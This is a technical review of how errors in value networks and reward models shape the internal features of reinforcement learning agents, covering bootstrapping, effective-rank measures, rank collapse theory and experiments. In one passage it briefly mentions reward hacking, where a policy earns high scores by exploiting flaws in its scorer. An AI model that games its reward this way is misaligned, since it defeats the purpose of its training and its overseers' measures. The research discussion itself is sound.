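# How errors in value functions and reward models affect learned features

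## Critics, features and the routes an error can take

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding good outcomes. The system chooses its actions using a policy, which in modern work is usually a neural network. Rewards often arrive late or rarely, and some can't be written as a formula, so many methods train a second network, a critic, to score how good a state, an action or a finished output is. The critic learns from limited data, so some of its scores are wrong, and the policy learns from those too. A wrong score can teach the policy a bad action. It is less obvious whether the error also damages the internal features that the policy uses for all its other actions, including ones the critic scored correctly.

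### A corridor with two rooms

In a simple example, a robot walks down a corridor. In room 1 it can leave by a side door, which earns 4 points and ends the episode, or walk on to room 2, which earns nothing. From room 2 it always walks on to the exit, which earns 10 points. Points lose a tenth of their value for each step of delay (a discount factor, γ, of 0.9). The actor is the network that chooses between the side door and walking on. Early in training, it picks each option half the time.

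A value network is a critic that predicts the total future reward. The correct prediction for room 2 is 10. In room 1, walking on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the side door is worth 4, so the room is worth 6.5 to an actor that chooses each option half the time. A value network can score states, written V(s), or actions within states, written Q(s,a) and usually called a Q-function. The advantage of an action is the difference between these two values, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Walking on has an advantage of +2.5 and the side door has an advantage of −2.5.

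The actor learns from these advantages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a family of algorithms in which the change in the actor's weights is proportional to Ψ · ∇log π(a|s). The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes action a more likely in state s. Ψ is a score for how good the action was, and the advantage is a common choice for it. With that choice, the update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

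The value network needs its own training targets, and there are two basic ways to get them. One is the Monte Carlo return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards the robot actually collected by the end of the episode. For a robot that walked on from room 1, this was 9. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that such returns can be noisy and are available only once the episode ends. The other is a bootstrapped target, r + γV(next state), which adds the reward from one real step to the value network's own discounted prediction of the rest. This reduces the noise, but any error in the prediction enters the target.

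Suppose the value network wrongly puts room 2 at 2 points. The bootstrapped target for walking on is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of the correct 9. After training on that target, the network's value for room 1 settles at (1.8 + 4) / 2 = 2.9. The advantages are then −1.1 for walking on and +1.1 for the side door. Their signs have flipped, so the actor learns to take the worse exit even though every reward the robot received was correct. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a critic with systematic errors can be worse than no critic, because the actor "may learn the wrong behavior efficiently".

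Monte Carlo returns protect the actor from this error. Suppose the critic still wrongly values room 1 at 2.9, but each advantage is the actual return minus that value. Walking on then gets 9 − 2.9 = 6.1 and the side door gets 4 − 2.9 = 1.1. Both advantages are wrong, but they still differ by 5, as they would with a perfect critic. Lambert gives the general rule that subtracting any quantity that depends only on the state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. A wrong value used this way can make individual updates noisier, but it does not bias them. In practice, most systems blend the two kinds of target through generalised advantage estimation, whose setting λ runs from 0 (one real step, then the network's prediction) to 1 (the full Monte Carlo return). How much a critic's errors bias the actor depends partly on λ.

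Reward models are a different kind of critic. Nobody has a formula for "a helpful answer", so developers collect comparisons in which a person or an AI prefers one answer to another, and train a network to score the preferred answer higher. According to Lambert, the standard design is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which reads the final hidden state at the last token and outputs one number. That number is used as the reward. A value network in the same training run instead predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come. Its targets come from the current policy's answers and shift as the policy changes, whereas the reward model is trained beforehand on a fixed set of comparisons. In the corridor, a faulty reward model would correspond to a wrong reward, say 12 points for the side door, and even a perfect value network would reproduce that error in its predictions.

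### What features are

In most of the literature, a network's features are the activations of its last hidden layer. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the Q-function as Q(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), a weighted sum of the features φ(s,a) with one weight in w per feature. All the layers before the output layer contribute to computing φ. An actor has the same structure, except that its weighted sums become action probabilities, or token probabilities in a language model.

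The features limit which values the output layer can produce. Suppose a network with two features represents walking on from room 1 as (1, 0) and walking on from room 2 as (0, 1). Weights of (9, 10) produce the correct values, 9 and 10, and other weights would produce any other pair. But if training moves the features to (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second value is always double the first, so no weights can produce 9 and 10 until the earlier layers change. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024), a survey of networks that lose the ability to learn, says more generally that when features occupy too few dimensions, dissimilar states get similar features and distinct values become hard to learn.

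### Four routes from a wrong score to the features

The most direct route is a shared trunk. Many systems save computation by using the same hidden layers for the actor and critic, splitting only at the end into an action head and a value head. Bista writes the usual training loss for such a network as L = L_policy + c_v·L_value − c_e·L_entropy, where the entropy term encourages exploration and c_v weights the value loss. If the targets in L_value are wrong, its gradient pushes the shared layers towards features that predict the wrong values, and the actor uses those same features. Standard code holds the advantages fixed while updating the actor, so the policy loss cannot alter the critic through them, but the gradient of the value loss still reaches the trunk.

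Another route is bootstrapping, which affects the critic's own features. The network trains on targets computed partly from its own earlier predictions, so an error in its value for room 2 enters the label for room 1, and the hidden layers adjust to fit that label. The adjusted network then helps produce the next targets. This loop does not exist when the critic trains on Monte Carlo returns.

A separate actor shares no hidden layers with the critic, but it still learns from the critic's output. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) notes that once the two networks have separate weights and optimisers, they interact only through the advantages. The advantages scale every gradient that passes through the actor's hidden layers, so the flipped signs in the corridor would change the actor's features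 as well as its choice of door. A wrong reward acts in the same way.

The last route is through the data the policy collects. A robot that has learned to prefer the side door rarely sees room 2, so the actor and critic both train mostly on room 1, and the critic gets few chances to correct the error that caused the preference. Garcin and colleagues distinguish this from the advantage route. A critic could train the actor to extract different information from the same observations, or it could steer the policy towards observations that contain more of that information. In the second case, the actor's features change even though the actor has become no better at extracting the information. Garcin and colleagues' measurements on one common algorithm support the second explanation.

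The routes an error can take depend on the algorithm. DQN (deep Q-network) has no separate actor. It computes Q for every action and usually takes the action with the highest value, so the policy uses the value network's features. Its target is r + γ max Q(next state, next action), computed with a delayed copy of the network to slow the feedback from its estimates to its targets. In offline training, the dataset is fixed in advance, so errors can't affect features by changing which data is collected.

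PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an actor and a value network together, and clips its objective to discourage large changes in the action probabilities at each round. The two networks can share hidden layers or have separate weights. Even with separate weights, errors in the value targets can still reach the actor's hidden layers in some variants. Phasic Policy Gradient, for example, periodically trains those layers to predict the value targets through an extra output head.

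When a language model is trained with PPO, errors can come from both the reward model and the value network. Lambert describes the value network as an additional copy of the model, separate from the policy, while Bista describes a value head that shares the policy's trunk. Developers commonly initialise the value network with the reward model's weights, so it starts with the reward model's features, including their flaws. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) drop the value network. They sample several answers to each prompt and compare each answer's reward with the others'. If the reward model scores every answer to a prompt two points too high, the excess cancels and does no harm, but errors that favour one answer over another still affect training.

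| Set-up | Shared trunk | Bootstrapping | Advantages or rewards | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Value network and policy are one network | Yes | No separate actor | Yes, unless offline |
| PPO, shared networks | Yes | Yes, weaker as λ nears 1 | Yes | Yes |
| PPO, separate networks | No | Yes, in the critic only | Yes | Yes |
| Language model, PPO with reward model | Only with a value head on the policy | In the value network; never in a fixed reward model | Yes, from both critics | Yes for answers; prompts usually come from a fixed set |
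| Language model, GRPO or RLOO with reward model | No | No | Yes, from the reward model | Yes for answers; prompts usually come from a fixed set |

### Measuring the state of the features

The most common measurement is effective rank: roughly, how many independent directions the features really use. Researchers feed a batch of states through the network and stack the features into a matrix Φ, one row per state. They then compute the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which say how strongly the features extend in each direction. Kumar and colleagues define the effective rank, or srank, as

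srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.01.

The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach 99% of the summed singular values. For example, a network with four features might have singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, which sum to 16.1. The top two make up 93% of that sum and the top three make up 99.4%, so the effective rank is 3.

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) square the singular values first, so their version counts the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance. The squares are 100, 25, 1 and 0.01, which sum to 126.01. The top two now account for 125/126.01, or 99.2%, so the rank is 2 for the same features and threshold. The two versions are easy to mix up. Klein and colleagues, for example, print the formula with unsquared singular values but describe it as a share of total variance.

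Other formulas give different answers. *Mind the Phase* (2026), a study of walking robots, uses one based on entropy, which can give fractional values and comes to about 2.4 here. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) divides the singular values by the square root of the number of states and counts how many exceed a fixed threshold. With 25 states and a threshold of 0.01, all four exceed it. Shrinking every feature a thousandfold reduces this count from 4 to 0 but leaves the relative measures essentially unchanged.

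The difference between a rank of 40 in one paper and 60 in another may be meaningless if the papers use different formulas. Trends are safer to compare. Moalla and colleagues tracked five rank formulas through the same training runs and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99, although the absolute values differed significantly. Even a falling rank is ambiguous, because some compression is useful. Garcin and colleagues describe an inspection task with two actions, accept and reject, where the ideal actor needs to sort its observations into only two groups. The concern is rank collapse, where rank falls so far that the network can no longer distinguish states that call for different treatment.

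Dead units are a cruder sign of trouble. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every state, the unit is dead. It contributes nothing to the network's output, and no gradient passes through it to repair its incoming weights. If every unit in the last hidden layer dies, the output is constant, so an actor gives the same action probabilities in every state. Some studies also count dormant units, whose average activation is very small compared with the rest of their layer.

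Capacity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. To measure it, Lyle and colleagues save copies of a network during training, then train each copy for a fixed number of steps to match the outputs of a freshly randomised network. If later copies end up with larger errors, the network has lost capacity. They use arbitrary targets because, in a game with almost no rewards, a broken network that can only output zero would fit its real targets almost perfectly.

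None of these measures shows whether the features represent the right things. A language model could have a high rank, no dead units and plenty of capacity even if its features tracked an answer's length in great detail and barely tracked the answer's accuracy.

### Telling the causes apart

Damaged features can occur alongside a bad critic without the critic having caused the damage. There are three possible explanations, and each needs a different repair.

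The critic's errors may be the cause. The way to test this is to replace the wrong scores with correct ones, change nothing else, and see whether the damage goes away. In the corridor, that means giving the value network the correct value of 10 for room 2.

The training procedure may instead be the cause, in which case an accurate critic would not have prevented the harm. As a policy improves, it visits new states and the true values change, so even perfect targets keep moving. PPO also trains on each batch of data several times, which may overfit the network to old experience. Moalla and colleagues report actors that collapse "regardless of the performance of the critic".

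The features may also be fine and only the policy bad. The robot that takes the side door may still have hidden layers that distinguish the two rooms well, with the mistake in the final weights. One way to find out is to freeze the hidden layers and retrain only the output layer on correct scores. If good behaviour returns, the features had kept the information the task needed. Reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, could occur with intact features or altered ones, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

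Bootstrapping makes these routes harder to separate because it feeds the critic's errors back into its training targets. Kumar and colleagues found that rank collapse disappeared when they switched from bootstrapped targets to Monte Carlo returns. That switch removes the critic's errors from the targets, but it also stops the targets from changing every time the network does, and either change could have prevented the collapse.

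## What theory predicts about features trained on wrong targets

A theorist can separate these two explanations by setting the critic's error to zero in the equations and keeping the bootstrapping, or by doing the reverse. This requires a heavily simplified network. Most of the models below treat the features as a table with one row per state, and let training change each row directly instead of through hidden layers.

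### What one wrong target does

In matrix form, the network's predictions are V = Φw, the feature matrix times the output weights. If training minimises ½‖y − Φw‖² for a vector of targets y, one gradient step with learning rate α changes the features like this:

Φ ← Φ + α(y − Φw)wᵀ

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) studies the continuous-time version of this step with bootstrapped targets, y = R + γPΦw. Here R lists the expected reward in each state, and P is the transition matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the probability of moving from state i to state j under the current policy.

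If the targets are y = y* + e, where y* holds the correct targets and e holds their errors, the step gains an extra term, α·e·wᵀ. The row of this term for state i is α·eᵢ·wᵀ, so it moves the features of every state with a wrong target along the same direction, w, in proportion to that state's error.

Take three states, two features and output weights w = (2, 1). The network starts out perfect, and then one target is wrong:

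| State | Features | Value | Correct target | Target used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With α = 0.1, the features of B become (0, 1) + 0.1 × 4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 1.4), and its value rises to 3, halfway to the wrong target. This one wrong target also makes B's features more similar to those of both other states. Their angle with C's features falls from 45° to about 15°, and their angle with A's falls from 90° to about 60°.

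The output weights change at the same time, by αΦᵀ(y − Φw), which here is (0, 0.4) and gives w = (2, 1.4). The value of C is now 3.4, which is wrong even though its target was correct. Because of this error, C's features also move on the next step. The features are also pushed in a slightly different direction, because w has changed. Over many steps, the accumulated damage lies along one direction if w hardly moves, but can spread over several if w changes direction substantially.

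### When the actor shares the layers

The same calculation works for a trunk that feeds both an actor and a value head. Let h be the trunk's output in some state, v = w·h the predicted value, and uₐ the actor head's weights for action a. The policy loss for a sampled action with advantage A is −A·log π(a|s), and the value loss is ½(y − v)² with weight c_v. Leaving out the entropy term, gradient descent pushes h in the direction

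A·(uₐ − ū) + c_v·(y − v)·w

where ū is the average of the actor head's weights over all actions, weighted by their probabilities. The chain rule then carries this push back into the trunk's own weights.

A target error e adds c_v·e·w to the value term. If the code computes the advantage as y − v, the error also adds e·(uₐ − ū) to the policy term. An error that depends only on the state averages out of the policy term, as it did in the corridor, but not out of the value term.

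For example, suppose two equally likely actions have head weights (0, 1) and (1, 0), and again e = 4 and w = (2, 1), with c_v = 0.5. The error adds (−2, 2) to the policy term when the actor takes the first action and (2, −2) when it takes the second, which average to zero. It adds (4, 2) to the value term both times. This error would only add noise to a separate actor's updates, but it steadily moves a shared trunk in the direction of the value head's weights, and the actor has to use the resulting features. Lowering c_v reduces this movement, but it doesn't stop errors that favour one action over another from also reaching the trunk through the policy term.

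### How a small bias becomes a large one

Suppose a faulty reward pays b too much at every step. A critic that starts out correct and trains in rounds on bootstrapped targets is off by b after one round. In the next round its targets contain the new b plus γ times the old error, so it is off by b + γb. After k rounds the error is

b(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

which approaches b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the error is 0.096 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 100, and it ends up at 1. A bias of a hundredth of a point per step has become a whole point.

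If every reward is too high by b, a Monte Carlo return is too high by b/(1 − γ), just as a bootstrapped value is. Bootstrapping makes a difference when the bias comes from the network itself. For instance, if each round of fitting overshoots its targets by 0.01, predictions trained on Monte Carlo returns stay 0.01 too high, but with bootstrapping and γ = 0.99 the error grows to 1.

If the reward is too high by the same amount at every step of a task that never ends, the value of every state and action rises equally, so the critic still ranks actions correctly. In an episodic task, the error is larger for states further from the end, so the critic overrates actions that prolong the episode. With an excess reward of 0.01 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, a state 10 steps from the end is overvalued by 0.096 and a state 100 steps from the end by 0.63.

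An equal error in every state can lower the effective rank of the features without changing the differences between them. In the earlier example with states A, B and C, with w held at (2, 1), suppose a reward bias of 1.5 per step raises every value by 150. Each row of Φ has to move by 30w, which is (60, 30), so the features become (61, 30), (60, 31) and (61, 31). The singular values change from 1.73 and 1 to about 117.7 and 0.97. The largest now makes up 99.2% of the sum, and the effective rank falls from 2 to 1. Someone tracking only the rank would diagnose a collapse, even though the network separates its states as well as before. The example is extreme, because real networks usually have a constant term in the output layer that can absorb much of a uniform bias, but it is a reason to be careful when interpreting falling ranks in critics whose values have inflated.

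### Where features settle when every reward is correct

Judging the effect of errors requires knowing how bootstrapping affects features without them. Training on bootstrapped targets is usually called temporal-difference (TD) learning, and several papers have shown that the features it favours are related to the eigenvectors of the transition matrix.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, and at each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches rooms with probability 0.1. If a feature is 1 in both rooms, its expected value one step later is still 1. If a feature is 1 in one room and −1 in the other, its expected value one step later is 0.8 times its current value. These two features, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the eigenvectors of the transition matrix P, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. A set of features spans an invariant subspace if applying P to any of them gives a linear combination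 of the same features. Such features suit bootstrapping because the output layer can always represent the part of the target that comes from the network's own predictions, γPΦw.

Lyle and Rowland reach these eigenvectors by giving the network very many output heads that all predict the same value, each with fixed random weights. With learning rates scaled down to match, the reward averages out of the feature updates, and the features follow Φₜ = exp(−t(I − γP))Φ₀. A feature's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays at the rate 1 − γλ. For the robot, with γ = 0.99, the (1, 1) component keeps 82% of its initial size at t = 20, while the (1, −1) component, the only one that differs between the rooms, keeps 1.6%.

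Lyle and Rowland prove that when there is no reward, the space spanned by K features approaches the space spanned by the top K eigenvectors of P, provided that the eigenvalues are real and all differ in size. The features themselves shrink to zero. The reward in this model is correct, and the predictions approach the correct value, which is also zero. Because its output weights are frozen, the network reaches that value by shrinking its features.

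In theory, adding heads that predict the values of randomly generated rewards keeps the features from converging to zero. In practice, a DQN-type agent with these heads did well on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very few rewards. The random rewards are unrelated to the game, so it seems that features can remain useful when trained on targets that are meaningless for the task, as long as the targets are varied.

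The prediction depends heavily on freezing the output weights. When Lyle and Rowland also trained these weights in a small four-room gridworld, one feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, as predicted, but later turned into a jagged one with the most negative eigenvalue.

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, make the opposite assumption. In their main model, the output weights learn so fast that they are always at the TD fixed point for the current features. The remaining errors are then uncorrelated with every feature. Since those errors also move the features, each feature can move only at right angles to all the existing ones. The matrix ΦᵀΦ therefore stays constant. The features rotate, but their lengths, the angles between them and their effective rank don't change.

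That proof holds for any reward, so in this model a faulty reward cannot cause rank collapse. It can, however, change which features are learned. With a single reward function, the features stop moving only when the predictions equal that reward's value function or when the output weights are zero. An error e in the reward shifts the value function by (I − γP)⁻¹e, and the features change to fit the shifted version.

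So in these two models, whether TD learning collapses features depends on how fast the last layer learns compared with the rest. Real networks tend to use one learning rate for all layers, which puts them somewhere in between. Tang and Munos tried a faster rate for the output layers of an Atari agent and found that it usually hurt performance. They explain that the output layers removed most of the error, leaving the layers below with little to learn from.

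If the environment is reversible, meaning that in the long run it moves from state i to state j as often as from j to i, a weighted measure of the value error provably never increases during training. This result doesn't require a fast output layer, but reversibility is a strong assumption. In 100 randomly generated environments that mostly violated it, the error still tended to fall, though not at every step.

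To show that the features pick out invariant subspaces of P, Tang and Munos also assume that P is symmetric, that the output layer learns quickly, and that the reward matrix satisfies RRᵀ = I. This last condition requires at least as many reward functions as states, so the guarantee doesn't cover a single ordinary reward. However, they got good results with at most eight random rewards in simulations with 30 states and two features.

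Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, drop the symmetry assumption but keep the fast output layer. They weight all states equally and give the network one prediction task per state. Any full set of features at which learning can stop then spans an invariant subspace of the transition matrix P. If P has a full set of real eigenvectors, a small disturbance moves the features away from any such subspace except the one with the largest eigenvalues.

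In an environment that cycles through three states, A to B to C and back to A, two of the transition matrix's eigenvalues are complex, and no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the top eigenvector. The features of a network with two features therefore rotate forever instead of converging. Le Lan and colleagues show that all the representations along this rotation are equally good for learning the value function afterwards, so movement in the features is weak evidence of a problem.

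They also compare TD learning with Monte Carlo training, which finds the top singular vectors of the matrix of true values. With one task per state and equal weights, the two methods agree when P is symmetric but generally not otherwise. Replacing bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns therefore generally changes which features the network should learn, even if both kinds of target are accurate. This effect is separate from removing errors and making the targets steadier, which the replacement also does.

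### Shrinkage over repeated rounds of bootstrapping

Kumar and colleagues offer a theory of why rank should fall under bootstrapping in particular. Their first model replaces the network with kernel regression, a method that predicts the value of an input from its similarity to the training inputs. Training runs in rounds. In each one the current Q-values produce a set of targets, yₖ = R + γPQₖ, where P now describes moves between state-action pairs under a fixed policy. The regression then fits those targets imperfectly:

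Qₖ₊₁ = A·yₖ, with A = G(cI + G)⁻¹

The matrix G holds the similarities between training inputs, and c > 0 is the strength of a smoothness penalty, which models the effect of stopping gradient descent early. A multiplies each pattern with eigenvalue g in G by g/(g + c). With c = 1, a pattern with g = 9 keeps 90% of its size and one with g = 0.1 keeps 9%. So A mostly preserves the patterns that the network fits easily and shrinks the rest.

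Starting from Q₀ = 0 and substituting each round into the next gives

Q₁ = A·R
Q₂ = A(R + γPA·R) = A(I + S)R, with S = γPA
Q₃ = A(I + S + S²)R

and in general Qₖ = A·Mₖ·R, where Mₖ = I + S + … + Sᵏ⁻¹. Each round of bootstrapping adds another power of S. Since S damps some directions more than others, the later terms mostly add to the directions that were already strong.

Theorem 4.1 makes this precise. It assumes that S is a normal matrix, one for which SSᵀ = SᵀS, because the singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A direction with eigenvalue λ in S then has the singular value |1 − λᵏ| / |1 − λ| in Mₖ. For eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.5:

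| Round k | Singular value for λ = 0.9 | Singular value for λ = 0.5 | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.00 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

If S is positive semi-definite (symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues), the ratio falls in every round and the effective rank of Mₖ never rises. Other normal matrices can have negative or complex eigenvalues, whose powers oscillate. Kumar and colleagues prove the decline for these matrices only along an infinite sequence of rounds, and they bound how far the rank can rise between those rounds.

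The reward R does not appear in Mₖ, so the shrinkage is the same whether R is accurate, biased or pure noise. The theory therefore describes damage caused by the training procedure, not by errors in the reward.

The predicted damage depends on the eigenvalues of S. The ratio in the table levels off at (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the larger singular value never exceeds 83% of the sum, so the effective rank stays at 2. The effective rank drops only with more extreme eigenvalues. With 0.99 and 0, the limits are 100 and 1, the first makes up just over 99% of the sum, and the effective rank ends at 1. Because γ caps the eigenvalues of S in this model, the effect should be strongest in tasks with long horizons.

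Some of the rank that Mₖ loses reflects the structure of true value functions, since states that lead to similar futures have similar values. If the regression were perfect, so that A = I, Mₖ would approach I + γP + γ²P² + …, which is exactly the matrix that turns rewards into correct values, and its singular values would spread apart in the same way. Kumar and colleagues argue that the network becomes unable to represent the correct Q-function as Mₖ loses rank, but the harmful part of the loss comes from the damping in A, and the theorem doesn't separate it from the rest.

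The normality assumption is also doubtful, because the product of a transition matrix and a smoothing matrix need not be normal. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues extend the result to nearly all matrices, but only for a version of effective rank based on the sizes of eigenvalues. The extended result carries over to the usual version only if S is close to normal. They could not check this directly, because nobody can compute S for a real network. Instead, they computed both versions for the features of trained networks and found almost identical trends.

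A second model in the same paper describes the features themselves, rather than Mₖ, which maps rewards to Q-values. It uses a deep linear network, which has several layers but no ReLUs or other nonlinearities. In such a network, each singular value σ of the feature matrix grows at a speed that depends on its current size. With four layers, the speed is proportional to σ^(4/3), so a singular value of 8 grows 16 times as fast as a singular value of 1 if the gradient favours both equally. This also happens in ordinary supervised learning. On this account, bootstrapping is a problem because each round starts from the network left by the previous one, so the effect accumulates.

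New rewards and transitions can push the rank back up between rounds. But when the targets are already close to the network's previous predictions, this push disappears and the rank falls. If this is right, a critic is most at risk as it approaches its final answer, when few would expect damage from wrong targets. The argument assumes that each round ends at the solution that minimises the fitting error plus a penalty on effective rank. This is a strong assumption, and it partly builds in the preference for low rank.

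### When the targets run away

A critic's errors can also amplify themselves until its value estimates grow without bound. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) call this self-excitation in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* and attribute it to how the network generalises.

The analysis mainly uses the neural tangent kernel, G(x, x′), which measures how much a small update that raises the network's prediction for input x also raises its prediction for x′. Let x be a state-action pair in the dataset and x* the next state together with the action that the network rates highest there. The target for x is r + γQ(x*). Training moves Q(x) towards this target, but the same update also changes Q(x*) and therefore the target. If γG(x*, x) is larger than G(x, x), the target moves away faster than Q(x) approaches it.

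Suppose G(x, x) = 1, G(x*, x) = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, and the prediction is 1 below its target. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises the prediction by 0.1 and the target by 0.135, so the gap grows to 1.035. After 100 steps it is about 31. The initial gap could have any source, including the random starting weights.

For a whole dataset, the vector of gaps u follows uₜ₊₁ = (I + ηB)uₜ, where η is the learning rate, B = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X), X is the set of recorded pairs, and X* is the set of their successors. Training diverges if B has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. This result assumes that the learning rate is tiny and that, after some point, the preferred actions stop changing and the kernel G keeps its shape. Yue and colleagues do not prove that the last two conditions hold, but they observed both on standard robot-control datasets.

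For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, a line fitted to steps 450 to 500 predicted a crash at step 605, and training crashed at that step. For a three-layer network trained with the Adam optimiser, the theory correctly predicted that Q-values would grow with the cube of training time.

In practice, the cause is bad extrapolation. In a small ReLU network, changing the prediction at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) by about 4.5 times as much. Critics therefore tend to overrate extreme actions, and these inflated values are then used in the training targets. With layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer for each input, the effect shrank with distance instead. Yue and colleagues trained CQL, an offline method designed to avoid overestimating values, on 1% of the usual data. Adding layer normalisation to the critic raised CQL's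 total score over nine tasks from 50 to 300, with the same rewards and data.

The gradient of Q with respect to the output weights is the feature vector φ, so the output layer contributes φ(x)·φ(x*) to the kernel G(x*, x). If the features of x and x* point the same way and those of x* are longer, the output layer pushes towards divergence. Once the gaps explode, the e·wᵀ term in the feature update explodes too, which should make one direction much larger than the rest. Yue and colleagues propose self-excitation as a mechanism behind rank collapse as well as divergence. The link is plausible, but their theorems cover the gaps and the size of the weights, not rank.

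### What the models leave out

The biggest omission in this theory is generalisation between states. Lyle and Rowland, Tang and Munos, and Le Lan and colleagues all give each state its own row of features, so a wrong target for state B doesn't change the features of state C until the output weights change. In a real network, B and C share hidden layers, so the first update towards the wrong target changes the features of both.

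Kernel regression can't model changes in learned features, because its similarities are fixed in advance. How much this matters depends on how the network's output is scaled. *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) analyses very wide two-layer networks. Under one scaling, the features stay close to their random starting point, so a wrong target could hardly damage them. Under another, they move freely and TD learning brings them to the best features for the value function that the rewards define, so wrong rewards would lead to the best features for the wrong function.

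The models also have no dead units, and in most of them bad early targets have no lasting effect. Lyle (2022) argues in her doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, that the unstructured targets early in training make deep reinforcement learning agents prone to memorising individual states instead of generalising. A linear model that converges to the same solution from almost any starting point can't reproduce this effect.

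Most of the feature theory also holds the policy fixed. Yue and colleagues let the preferred actions depend on the critic, but they use a fixed dataset and omit the slowly averaged copy of the network that many systems use to compute targets. None of these models includes a separate actor that learns from a critic's advantages, or a reward model trained on preferences. The error e in the first equation is also taken as given. In a real run, it depends on the critic's current features and on which states the policy has visited, and both change in response to e.

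## Experiments that intervene on value networks

Experimenters can change a network's value errors only indirectly, by altering something that influences them, such as the training targets, the actions used to compute those targets or the optimiser. They then observe how the network's features change. The three most informative sets of experiments date from 2020, 2021 and 2024. All three used small networks, with a few hundred features in the last hidden layer, and later work has qualified their conclusions.

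### Rank collapse in value networks

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory of shrinkage on DQN, which played Atari games, and on SAC (soft actor-critic), which controlled simulated robots. SAC handles continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and its actor and value networks have separate weights. In the offline Atari runs, DQN learned from a random 5% or 20% of 50 million recorded transitions. The researchers regularly fed 2,048 transitions through the value network and computed the effective rank of its features.

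The rank fell after an initial period of learning. On Atari, networks with 512 features ended up using only 20 to 100 directions. Game scores generally fell too, and the drop in rank tended to begin around the time the score peaked. Quadrupling the data did not prevent it. The rank also fell under CQL, the offline method that limits overestimated values, so overestimating actions outside the dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

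In the online runs, where the agent keeps collecting data, Kumar and colleagues varied the number of updates per environment step. DQN normally makes one update every four steps. With more frequent updates, the rank fell earlier and further, and scores were worse. Some of this could reflect more training, but the pattern held in four of five games when they compared networks after the same number of updates. With SAC, the rank fell on Ant, a four-legged robot, but rose on three simpler robots, where SAC performed well even with many updates per step.

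Kumar and colleagues showed that the lost rank mattered using a gridworld, a small maze whose optimal values, Q\*, can be calculated exactly. They took the network's features at various points in training and looked for the output weights that best reproduced Q\*. The error of the best fit rose steadily as the rank collapsed, which means the features could no longer produce the right values even with ideal output weights. When the researchers gave every cell its own separate input, the rank fell by only about five and the features could still fit Q\*.

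### Swapping the targets

To find the cause of the collapse, Kumar and colleagues changed the targets and the way the network trained on them:

| Training targets | Are the targets correct? | Do they change during training? | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, policy improving | Not in general | Yes | Falls |
| Bootstrapped, policy fixed | Not in general | Yes | Falls |
| Bootstrapped, network reinitialised every round | Not in general | Yes | Falls |
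| True values of the current policy | Yes | Yes, with the policy | Rises |
| Optimal values Q\* | Yes | No | Stays much higher |
| Monte Carlo returns | On average | No | Rises, then levels off |

The reinitialised network started every round with new random weights, so earlier rounds could affect it only through the targets they had produced. Its rank still fell. This supports the kernel model, in which the damage passes through the targets, over the explanation that each round starts from weights damaged in the previous one.

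Training on the true values of the current policy comes closest to separating the effects of moving targets from those of wrong ones. The researchers recalculated these values as the policy changed, so the targets moved but were always correct. The rank didn't fall significantly, and it rose with longer training, so moving targets alone were not enough to cause a collapse. This test used only the gridworld, because nobody can calculate the true values of an Atari policy.

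Monte Carlo returns are noisy, yet networks trained on them did not collapse on any of the five Atari games. Random errors in fixed targets therefore seem to do little harm to rank, at least at Atari's noise level.

The table has no row for targets that are systematically wrong but come from outside the network. In every run that collapsed, the network trained on its own predictions, which contained errors. Kumar and colleagues concluded that bootstrapping caused the collapse, but their comparisons can't show whether bootstrapping would do the same damage if the predictions were accurate.

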